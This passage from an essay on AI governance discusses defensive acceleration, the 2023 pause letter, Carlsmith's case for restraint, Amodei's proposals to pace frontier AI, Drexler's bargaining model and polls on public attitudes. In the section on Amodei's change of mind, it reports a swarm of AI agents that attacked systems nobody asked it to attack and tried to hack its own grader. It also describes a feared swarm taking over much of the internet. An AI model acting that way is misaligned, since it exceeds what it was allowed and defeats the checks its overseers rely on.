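Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the alarm was an overreaction. The outcome cannot settle this, because a successful defence and an exaggerated threat both end without a disaster. The episode does show that defenders can act within days when a flaw is well known and a fix is ready. Most of the flaws reported in Anthropic's backlog are not well known and have no fix ready, and many servers still run outdated versions of PHP.

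### When both sides have the same model

Glasswing depended on defenders having the model first. Security Affairs quotes Anthropic's warning that many companies will soon have equally capable models, and that none has safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Defenders' one lasting advantage is that once everyone installs a repair, no attacker can exploit that flaw, however good the attacker's model. But a head start of a few months helps little if the repair takes years.

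Critics also doubt that "defensive" is a clear category. The economist Glen Weyl told Big Think that he did not find the distinction coherent, and asked "Defensive of who, from what?" Buterin replies that people also argue over what counts as freedom without giving up the idea, and that unclear cases at the edges do not defeat the principle. This is a fair answer for air filters, which are almost useless as weapons. It is weaker for general-purpose AI, where the whole technology is an unclear case. d/acc can guide who gets a general-purpose model first and what they do with it, but cannot classify the model as defensive or offensive.

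Defences also depend on slow institutions, such as hospitals that must update their computers or landlords who must install filters. Buterin proposes combining liability with public funding. Companies that could be sued over insecure equipment would have a reason to pay people to check and repair the open-source software they rely on. He also favours designs that limit the damage from undiscovered flaws, such as browsers that isolate each website from the rest of the computer.

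### Who should have access

Glasswing was defensive and differential but not decentralised, because one company chose who could use the model. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic widened access through three tiers in October 2026. Wider access would let more maintainers protect their own software but would also make misuse harder to prevent.

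Buterin worries more than most about leaving such choices to a few people. In nine small online polls in 2023, he asked whether people would rather delay advanced AI by ten years or let one group monopolise it. Delay won all nine, though his followers are not typical of the public. The result led him to wonder whether a ban on the most advanced AI research might be more popular than licences for a few companies.

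He does not think giving everyone powerful AI would be stable either. Ethereum's supporters had to make a deliberate effort to stop one program from dominating their network, cutting its share from over 70% to under 45%. He fears that the strongest superintelligent system could pull so far ahead that nobody could restore the balance. He would prefer AI that extends what people can do, eventually through links between brains and computers. He accepts that such links would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so he wants open-source developers to lead the work.

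He answers that clean air and quick tests help against engineered germs regardless of who made them or where. These defences work against many airborne diseases, but they would not help wild plants and animals exposed to mirror bacteria.

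## From pausing AI to pacing it, 2023 to 2026

Buterin wanted a way to slow AI development because defences take time to build. In March 2023, eight months before his first d/acc essay, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable language model, about a week earlier.

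### The six-month pause

More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories would use the time to agree on safety rules, which independent experts would audit. Other AI research could continue.

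The letter drew conflicting objections. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short, and called for an indefinite worldwide halt. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors complained that the letter focused on imagined future minds while companies were already exploiting workers and spreading biased systems. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and that letting them halt technologies they did not understand would set a terrible precedent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause.

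It also lacked a way to check compliance. OpenAI had not disclosed how large GPT-4 was or how much computing power it took to train, so nobody outside the company could tell whether a rival's unfinished system would be more powerful. No major company announced a pause. Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in the month he signed. Rivals took almost a year to clearly match GPT-4, but the delay reflects OpenAI's lead and is little evidence that they held back.

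The letter may have had more effect on politics. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to test AI models. ChatGPT's sudden popularity would probably have prompted some of this anyway.

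The institute's October 2025 statement dropped the six-month limit and called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it. Its signatories ranged from Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. In a poll for the institute, 64% of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

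The new target was narrower in one respect, since companies could keep improving ordinary AI. But nobody knows in advance which training run will produce superintelligence. Reynolds had raised the same problem about assemblers, arguing that a ban on the final device would permit all the research leading up to it. The statement also left open who would decide whether scientists agreed or the public had consented.

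### If someone will build it anyway

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, writing for Mechanize between the two appeals, argued that somebody will inevitably automate the economy, and the failure of the first appeal seems to support them. Even if they are right, it is still undecided when this will happen, how, and who will do it.

How long a pause can delay AI depends on how many developers join it. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), Amodei says the leading American AI companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese ones seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If one American company stops, a rival will probably catch up within months, whereas all of them stopping together might gain up to a year before China catches up. A longer delay would need China's agreement. Someone can therefore accept that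 a pause by one company achieves little and still favour one that many companies join.

How a society manages a technology matters even when the technology spreads everywhere. Every rich country adopted the car, but American road deaths per mile driven have fallen by about three-quarters since the mid-1960s. Better medicine and roads explain some of the fall, and seat belts, crash tests and drink-driving laws explain much of the rest.

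People who want to build AI quickly also think it matters who builds it. Amodei's main reason for not stopping is that an authoritarian state might develop it first, which would not be a reason if every builder produced the same result.

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, also rejects the premise. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he writes that nothing about AI's future is inevitable and that new technologies develop in whatever direction is profitable. Regulation can change what is profitable. This argument fits the solar panel subsidies better than it fits a military race, because governments will pay for weapons that no private customer wants.

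### Carlsmith's case for building the brakes

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, sets out what a slowdown would have to achieve. Carlsmith names three things that determine whether people can develop advanced AI safely:

- **Safety progress** is the ability to make each new level of AI safe.
- **Risk evaluation** is the ability to measure and forecast how dangerous the next step would be.
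- **Capability restraint** is the ability to hold back or redirect development when safety requires it.

The argument for restraint is that safety work takes time, and if developers do not have enough of it before each step, they will build something they cannot control. AI systems can do much of the safety research themselves, but they need time too. Carlsmith thinks opponents of restraint should either deny that such a situation could arise or admit that, if it does, "our plan is to die".

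Carlsmith's strongest recommendation is to build brakes, meaning the monitoring, laws and agreements that would let governments slow AI down if the evidence got worse. This does not require stopping now. Brakes are worth having even if the chance of needing them is small, provided they cost little to maintain and nobody can misuse them, though preventing misuse is harder than keeping the cost low.

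Computing power gives governments some leverage because the most advanced AI needs huge numbers of chips from a few suppliers. Algorithms are harder to control because researchers can improve them with little equipment, and every improvement lets a developer working in secret do more with the same chips.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose inspectors miss 2% of the world's AI chips, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, close to what the research group Epoch AI estimated for language models in 2024. If the hidden developers had the best algorithms, their chips could do as much as all the world's chips can do today after

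ln 50 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 3.6 years.

If inspectors missed only 0.2%, the figure would be 5.7 years, so inspection ten times as thorough adds just two years. If inspectors still missed 2% but algorithms improved 1.5-fold each year instead of threefold, it would be almost ten years. A long pause therefore depends more on slowing algorithmic research than on finding the last hidden chips. A halt would slow that research somewhat by itself, since researchers need chips to test their ideas.

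Restarting is also difficult. Carlsmith calls a simple halt "red-lighting" and approval of the next step "green-lighting". An international body that gives approval has to examine new systems closely, which may be impossible without revealing each country's algorithms to the others. Governments could agree to halt first and decide how to restart later, but they would have to decide quickly if the halt began to fail.

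Carlsmith worries most that international restraint could concentrate power. A body that can stop everyone else's AI work and decide when it resumes might end up controlling the only advanced AI. Democracies might also slow down while authoritarian states did not. A badly designed slowdown could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer, and end in the sudden leap that Bostrom warned about. Carlsmith still thinks people should try hard to make restraint possible, and is more hopeful about domestic rules than international ones, though not very hopeful about either.

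### What changed Amodei's mind

In 2025, Amodei spoke of steering the bus. On 12 September 2026, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that steering was no longer enough. He gave two reasons.

The first was speed. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand the systems. In November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, supported part of this claim. According to Ortutay, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the acceleration to AI.

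The second reason was an incident that summer involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The agents did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over much of the internet.

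He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently or deceive anyone effectively, so he compared safety research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can see how things go wrong in current models, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

This is a good argument about laboratory research, and it matches Bostrom's advice to pause late rather than early. It is less convincing about institutions. The 2023 signatories wanted shared safety rules and independent auditors, both of which Amodei was still asking for in September 2026. Companies could have prepared these without a dangerous model to study.

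### Three steps

Amodei's plan had three steps, which governments and companies did not have to take strictly in order.

First, every leading AI company would give outside evaluators the same ongoing access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Without them, no company could know whether its rivals were slowing down. Anthropic immediately committed to this step.

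Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need their governments' help, partly because competition law can treat rivals that agree to hold back a product as a cartel.

Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He still wanted the United States to restrict chip exports to China, which gives Chinese leaders reason to suspect that pacing is a way to keep them behind. The Soviet Union raised a similar objection to the Baruch Plan.

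Altman replied within hours, agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising evaluators the same access at OpenAI (*Pacing the frontier*, Reece, 2026). *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post, reports that Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft were also in favour. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed, and Washington dismissed the idea as a hoax.

### Five principles for a law

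Other people had begun to complain that nobody could say what pacing meant. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht explained that pacing is appealing because it lets a society go faster when it feels secure and slower when it does not, whereas a pause halts progress and then resumes it, perhaps in a worse position. But without a definition, supporters could promise anything and opponents could attack things nobody had proposed.

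Amodei gave part of an answer on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh, whose summary gives most of these details:

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment when a frontier model starts training or internal use, as well as at release; disclosure of serious incidents |
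| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access, similar to the supervisors who work inside some banks |
| Speed limit | A wait before a significantly more capable model may help to improve the next one |
| Pacing | No training or deployment beyond certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security |

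For the fifth principle, Amodei considered two methods: limiting the computing power that companies spend on research, and stopping a company from training or deploying a model until its safeguards caught up. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that he was open to both but preferred the second because it rewards safety work. A company that solves its safety problems could move on, while a limit on computing power would hold back careful and careless companies equally.

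Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants its benefits, does not want authoritarian states to build it first, and believes that people can build it safely. Yet his preferred method is a conditional pause. Unlike the 2023 proposal, it would stop one company at a time, and only when that company's safeguards lagged behind its AI's capabilities. The effect would depend on where officials set the thresholds, and nobody knows how to measure whether safety has kept up with capability.

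He also rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds. The case for steering in the worked comparison at the start relied on the same assumption. It is surely true to some extent, but it does not show that careful development reduces the risk enough.

### What the speed limit would do

Amodei suggested a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which it will not use a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Safety and security teams may use the new model immediately.

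The effect depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose its successor would take 120 days to build with the new model's help, and research goes half as fast without it. A 14-day wait then delays the successor by seven days. The second case in the table assumes much faster self-improvement, with a successor after 30 days and research ten times slower without the new model.

| Wait | Days to build the next model, modest speed-up | Days to build the next model, extreme speed-up |
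|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 30 |
| 14 days | 127 | 43 |
| 60 days | 150 | 84 |
| 90 days | 165 | 111 |

The figures are invented, but they show an attractive feature of the rule. It slows a company more as its models do more of the research, from hardly at all when they contribute little to a great deal when they do most of it. The figures also show that Anthropic's version is mild, at least for now.

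A company could weaken the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. Safety and capability research also overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions better usually makes it more useful too. The embedded evaluators would have to judge whether a team allowed to use the new model was really working on safety.

### Who should decide

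Karpf agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry set its own pace. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Karpf also finds it misleading to compare METR to bank supervisors. Banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them, and METR can't punish anybody.

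The November essay partly answers this objection by calling for outside testers with legal power to block a model. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm from carelessness even if they obeyed every rule, and wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas. Someone seeking only to escape regulation would be unlikely to ask for these things. Still, until a law exists, Anthropic decides how long to wait and can change its mind. It also answers to many more shareholders since going public on 19 November, when it raised $81 billion.

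The political theorist Helene Landemore would give the decision to ordinary people. Her essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* proposes a citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lot hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Irish governments have used such assemblies for difficult questions. In 2017 one recommended legalising abortion, and two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum.

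An assembly could find out whether informed citizens accept a risk, which the 2025 statement gives no way to do. Its members would not own shares in AI companies or be running for election. But governments can ignore the result. President Macron dropped or weakened many of a French climate assembly's proposals. The process can also be slow. Eighteen months passed between the Irish assembly's first meeting on abortion and the referendum, longer than Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China. An assembly would be better suited to deciding what level of risk is acceptable than to ruling on each new model.

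### Racing while urging restraint

Amodei defends Anthropic's position at the front of the race with a theory he calls the "Race to the Top", in which a leading company attracts staff and customers by adopting a good practice, and rivals copy the practice to compete. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that the other companies then nearly always take more interest in that practice. He admits that the theory works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

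In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic leads its rivals to copy its safety practices but also draws them into its race towards superintelligence. This would be worthwhile if the practices were strong enough to make superintelligence safe, but Mowshowitz considers them badly inadequate. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still set an example. He does support much of the proposed law, including its treatment of liability and state powers.

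METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast strengthens this criticism. The reply is that without Anthropic, rivals would move almost as fast and take less care. Nobody can observe what would happen without Anthropic, but a rival did follow at least once, when Altman quickly promised to admit evaluators.

Others have lost patience. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had already broken with the company, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory.

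### Could a pause become permanent?

Amodei and Leicht both think a full pause would be a mistake. Bostrom's objection, that a short moratorium might never end, is the most serious because AI's benefits would then be lost rather than delayed. Katja Grace, whose work on slowing AI helped revive the subject in 2022, instead considers too little restraint a far larger error than too much.

Her ranking suggests an answer to Bostrom. People who have paused for too long can still change their minds, while people who have gone too fast may not get another chance. Each year of a pause, more people would have a reason to end it, such as a sick relative or a business plan, and companies that expected to earn trillions of dollars from AI would press constantly for a restart.

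Two common objections to a pause, that governments could not enforce it and that it could last forever, are hard to hold together, because a pause can last only if governments can enforce it. But a pause could still fail in both ways in sequence. Some developers could evade it at first, and it could then become permanent after frightened governments created an authority strong enough to stop them. This risk is close to Carlsmith's worry about concentrated power, and is a reason to give any such authority a narrow task and an expiry date. It applies much less to Amodei's proposal, under which a company could resume as soon as it met the conditions.

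### What companies did

Anthropic had taken several costly steps by the end of November. It had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, to protect the model from theft and improve its behaviour. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei called these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

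The training delay is modest compared with the acceleration. If a company improving its models at twice last year's rate made no progress for six weeks of the year, it would still average about 1.8 times last year's rate. The real effect is smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence that investors reward restraint, particularly as rumours were circulating that the company had found a way to break encryption, but it suggests that shareholders will tolerate a short delay.

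The biosecurity group SecureBio, the consulting firm Accenture and METR now have evaluators inside Anthropic, according to Johnson. Accenture is the least independent of the three because it is also Anthropic's business partner. In December 2025 the two companies announced plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Anthropic's models.

Other companies gave fewer signs of slowing. Altman postponed OpenAI's own share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions", but on the day he said so, OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more persistent and independent. Google released its fourth new model in seven weeks on 18 November, although the head of its AI laboratory had welcomed Amodei's plan. These releases show that Anthropic's pause did not spread quickly, though they do not prove faster progress, because each step may be small. *We Must Pace the Frontier*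 (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's first essay, quotes Anthropic's warning that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without producing wider deliberation.

### What governments did

On 29 September President Trump brought the heads of the leading AI companies to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as an achievement in itself, while Amodei called it only "a start".

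*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary, which leaves it open to Karpf's objection about bank supervisors. It also mentions possible future laws, which became more likely in November, when Democrats won the House in an election partly shaped by anger at AI and data centres. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had promised in September to make AI regulation a top priority, though Trump could veto what they pass.

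The United States and China have also begun to cooperate a little. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it would not limit what either country builds.

Two broader proposals followed in November. On the 23rd the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" to keep humans in control of AI, with independent checks and disclosure of incidents. Britain will pursue the compact in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of large economies.

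Both are invitations to negotiate, and the timetable is tight. In September 2026 Amodei thought a dangerous swarm of agents might be possible between March and September 2027. Guterres's deadline is after that, in November 2027, and governments would still have to carry out whatever they agreed.

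## Whether knowledge of the benefits brings support and cooperation, 2018 to 2026

Eric Drexler thinks rivals would see far less to fight over if they understood how much wealth AI could create. Similarly, AI's supporters often hope the public will welcome the technology once people know what it can do. The hope that rivals will cooperate rests mainly on theory, because nobody can run experiments on rival governments, but pollsters and psychologists have gathered evidence about the public.

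### Drexler's Paretotopian argument

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk in London, Drexler used "Paretotopia" for a range of futures in which every party gains a great deal. He expected AI to make these futures possible by automating research and production.

He imagined two parties dividing a stock of resources. If the stock is fixed, whatever one gains the other loses. Drexler compared this with a stock that grows by half and one that grows a thousandfold. If each party starts with 0.5 units, the possible divisions include these:

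| Division | After growth of 50% | After thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.75 each | 500 each |
| One party takes 90% of the total | 1.35 and 0.15 | 900 and 100 |
| One party takes all the growth | 1 and 0.5 | 999.5 and 0.5 |

A party that starts with half of the total and ends with a tenth is much poorer if the total has grown by 50%, but 200 times richer if it has grown a thousandfold. Drexler concluded that in the second case, getting a reasonable share matters much more than getting the largest one. He added that "greed brings risk", because a party that tries to take everything will provoke a conflict it might lose.

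In a 2024 essay with the same title, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he stated explicitly that the prospect of abundance changes incentives only if people understand it in advance. They also have to see it as one large change, because if they see a series of small steps, each step looks like the 50% case. World output has grown by around 3.5% a year. At that rate a 50% increase takes 12 years and a thousandfold increase takes about 200, so no government has ever had reason to plan for a thousandfold increase.

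### When sharing beats fighting

The strength of the argument depends on how much a leader values extra resources. Suppose two powers hold 0.5 units each, the total grows from 1 to 1,000, and value is the base-10 logarithm of resources, so that every tenfold increase is worth one point. An equal share then gains

log₁₀(500 ÷ 0.5) = 3.0,

and taking everything gains

log₁₀(1,000 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 3.3.

If a power that fights for everything has a chance *f* of gaining nothing, sharing is better when

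(1 − *f*) × 3.3 < 3.0,

which means when *f* is above about 9%. Few wars offer a 91% chance of total victory. But if value is simply proportional to resources, sharing gains 499.5 and taking everything gains 999.5, so a leader should fight unless the chance of gaining nothing is above about 50%.

| Growth in total resources | Threshold with logarithmic value | Threshold with proportional value |
|---|---|---|
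| 1.5 times | 63% | 75% |
| 10 times | 23% | 53% |
| 1,000 times | 9% | 50% |
| 1 million times | 5% | 50% |

With logarithmic value, having everything instead of half is always worth 0.3 points more, because it is one doubling. Growth changes only how much a power risks by fighting for everything. With proportional value, the gain from having everything grows as fast as the value of the half share, so the leader would be willing to take a 50-50 gamble even with unlimited abundance.

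The 9% threshold may be too high. Drexler points out that most people would care more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about doubling a windfall of $100 million, although the two are equal on a logarithmic scale. If each tenfold increase were worth half as much as the one before, the threshold would fall below 3%. A defeated power may also end up poorer than it began. If it lost nine-tenths of what it had, the threshold would be 7% on the logarithmic scale.

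### What rivals want besides wealth

Governments also compete for rank. Drexler answered in 2018 that growth can lift everyone without changing their order. In his example, billionaires build starships while the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. This might satisfy people who want to keep their place, but two powers that each want to be first cannot both succeed. If a leader minds a tenfold gain by the rival half as much as they value a tenfold gain of their own, and the winner of a fight takes all the growth, the chance of losing needed to deter a fight rises from 9% to 36%. If the leader minds the rival's gain as much as they value their own, the threshold is 50%, and an equal share of a thousandfold increase is worth nothing to them. Drexler accepts that the desire for power over others remains a problem for his argument.

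Military fears are harder to answer, because an equal division gives each side 500 units, enough to build weapons on a scale that neither could have built before. Drexler asserts in his essay that defences can keep both sides safe even when one is richer, but he leaves the demonstration for elsewhere. His 1986 plan also lacked a demonstration, because it relied on shields that nobody could yet describe.

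Europe before the First World War is a discouraging precedent. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the English journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest was no longer profitable because modern economies depended too much on one another. The book was a bestseller in many languages, and war broke out four years later. German generals feared that Russia's army would be too strong to fight by about 1917, and they did not expect to get rich from the war. Leaders can therefore go to war for reasons that a forecast of shared wealth does not address, though one case cannot show that knowing the benefits of peace is useless.

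Even a government that wants to share has to trust its rival to keep sharing. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states may fight even when a peaceful bargain would suit both, because a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to demand more later. If the calculation includes a 20% chance that the rival breaks the agreement and takes all the growth, sharing is worth 2.4 points instead of 3.0, and the threshold rises by 18 percentage points to 27%. Inspectors who removed that distrust could therefore do as much for peace as a better forecast. Drexler hoped that AI would also help by enabling agreements that nobody can carry out today.

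Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) proposed a different way to secure the bargain. A coalition of democracies would gain a decisive lead in AI, then offer AI's benefits to countries that supported it, until even its adversaries were better off accepting. He compared this to Atoms for Peace. The offer gives rivals a reason to join, but the plan relies on the military lead they fear, so it also gives them a strong reason to stop the coalition from gaining that lead.

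### Leaders who doubt the forecast

Drexler said in 2018 that the technologies policymakers found credible and those that physics allowed did not overlap at all. A leader who expects ordinary growth will not be moved by an argument about abundance. But they don't have to be certain of it either. Suppose a leader thinks resources will grow either a thousandfold or by only 50%:

| Leader's belief in thousandfold growth | Chance of gaining nothing above which sharing is better |
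|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 100% | 9% |

Raising the belief from 10% to 50% lowers the threshold by 24 points, and raising it from 50% to certainty lowers the threshold by only seven more. This is the best argument that understanding matters, because a leader who merely took the possibility seriously would become much more cautious.

Drexler proposed preparing agreements before leaders believed they were needed. Researchers and former officials would hold informal "track two" talks and work from assumptions that sounded reasonable, such as very cheap solar power rather than energy on the scale of the solar system. He wanted policies acceptable to the American military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor. The drafts would be ready when AI's progress gave governments a "hard shove". The advice resembles Carlsmith's case for building brakes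 early, and it takes little enough effort to be worth following even if AI never pushes governments to act.

So far, growing belief in AI's benefits has not clearly made governments more cooperative. Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by 2025 and 2026 opportunity, not risk, was driving many political decisions about AI. In those years the United States and China competed over chips, and by late 2026 they had begun to set up a hotline. Drexler could reply that these leaders believed in large gains but not in a thousandfold increase. His model predicts rivalry when growth is moderate.

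### What the public expects

Anthropic has measured how far its staff's expectations of AI differ from those of other Americans. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked both groups mostly the same questions. The economist Charles Jones, who modelled the trade-off between growth and extinction, was one of the researchers. A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports samples of 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, and the growth rates that Anthropic's economic model produces from their answers.

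| Expectation or experience | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less (people who use it at work) | 26% | 59% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 (people with jobs) | 5% | Over half |
| Median economic growth in 2030 implied by the answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

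Anthropic's staff know more about AI, but they may expect more from it for other reasons. The company attracts people who already believe in the technology, and many of them will profit if it succeeds. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. Someone who became convinced of AI's abilities might therefore become more worried as well as more hopeful.

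Even the growth that people inside a leading AI company expect is too slow to produce Drexler's full result within a politician's usual horizon. If output grew by 17.1% every year, a thousandfold increase would take 44 years, longer than most leaders' careers. Over ten years, output would grow almost fivefold, and sharing would be the better bet only if fighting carried more than about a 30% chance of gaining nothing.

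A Pew Research Center report from April 2025 found the same gap between insiders and the public. In it, 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. A study of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, published the same year by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, found that two-thirds used AI regularly but fewer than half were willing to trust it.

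Americans already know of benefits they would like from AI. YouGov polled 51,993 of them for Anthropic in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Anthropic (2026) reports that 48% put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, compared with 36% for helping people with disabilities. Job losses were the most common fear in every state. Nationally, 64% feared them, and the next most common fear, at 56%, was that people would become too dependent on AI to think for themselves. *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news article on the same poll, reports that 71% want AI regulated and only 15% trust AI companies to manage what they build.

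Opinion was still divided a year later. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably in early October and 45% unfavourably. The figures had been 42% and 51% in September, but a change between two polls a month apart may not last. More people used AI every week than approved of it, so some evidently use it without approving of it. A person can dislike AI's effect on the country and still find it useful for tasks such as writing emails.

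### When knowing less goes with wanting more

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports evidence against the knowledge-deficit view, on which the people who understand AI best should be the keenest to use it. The paper first describes four polls in which about two-thirds or more of respondents expected knowledgeable people to want AI more. All 36 senior managers at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew a lot about the technology.

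The researchers then ran seven studies, most of which used a multiple-choice test of knowledge about AI. Four of them show the range:

| People studied | Measure of receptivity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in 27 countries | Agreement that AI products are useful and trustworthy | Less receptive in countries with more AI expertise |
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to let AI write their assignments | Low scorers were more willing |
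| 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | Low scorers reported more use |
| 1,006 adults | Preference for AI or a person on ten tasks | Low scorers preferred AI more for tasks that seem to need human qualities, and less for other tasks |

The effect was moderate. A student who answered ten more of the 25 questions correctly was about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI for an assignment. More than 40% of the students failed an attention check, but excluding them did not change the statistical significance of the result.

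In one study, low scorers feared AI more and rated it as less capable, but were still more interested in using it. Tully and colleagues attribute this interest to a sense that AI is magical. Someone who does not know how a program can judge whether a joke is funny may suppose that it has a sense of humour and be awed, while someone who knows that it matches patterns is less impressed. This explanation fits the last study well, because low scorers lost their enthusiasm when the task was one that people expect a machine to do.

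Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth*, reanalysed the data on the 401 online workers and narrowed the result. The original researchers had averaged together five kinds of tool. For image generators, health apps and other tools that most people had never tried, people who scored one standard deviation higher had about a third lower odds of having used them. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link was weak, and it was statistically significant only with some choices of which other differences between people to control for. Since chatbots are the form of AI that most people know, the finding about past use may reflect curiosity about unfamiliar products more than attitudes to AI.

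These studies are evidence about who wants AI, but they don't test what would happen if more people learned about it. Tully and colleagues did not teach their participants anything, whereas five weeks of lessons did make students more favourable to genetically modified food. The comparison between countries also has another explanation, because poorer countries tend to have both fewer AI specialists and more to gain from cheap tutors and medical advice. The link remained after the researchers allowed for income, schooling and life expectancy, but 27 countries are too few to rule out every other difference. The studies do weaken the assumption that ignorance must produce resistance, but they measure willingness to use a product, which is different from willingness to live next to a data centre.

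### Opposition to data centres

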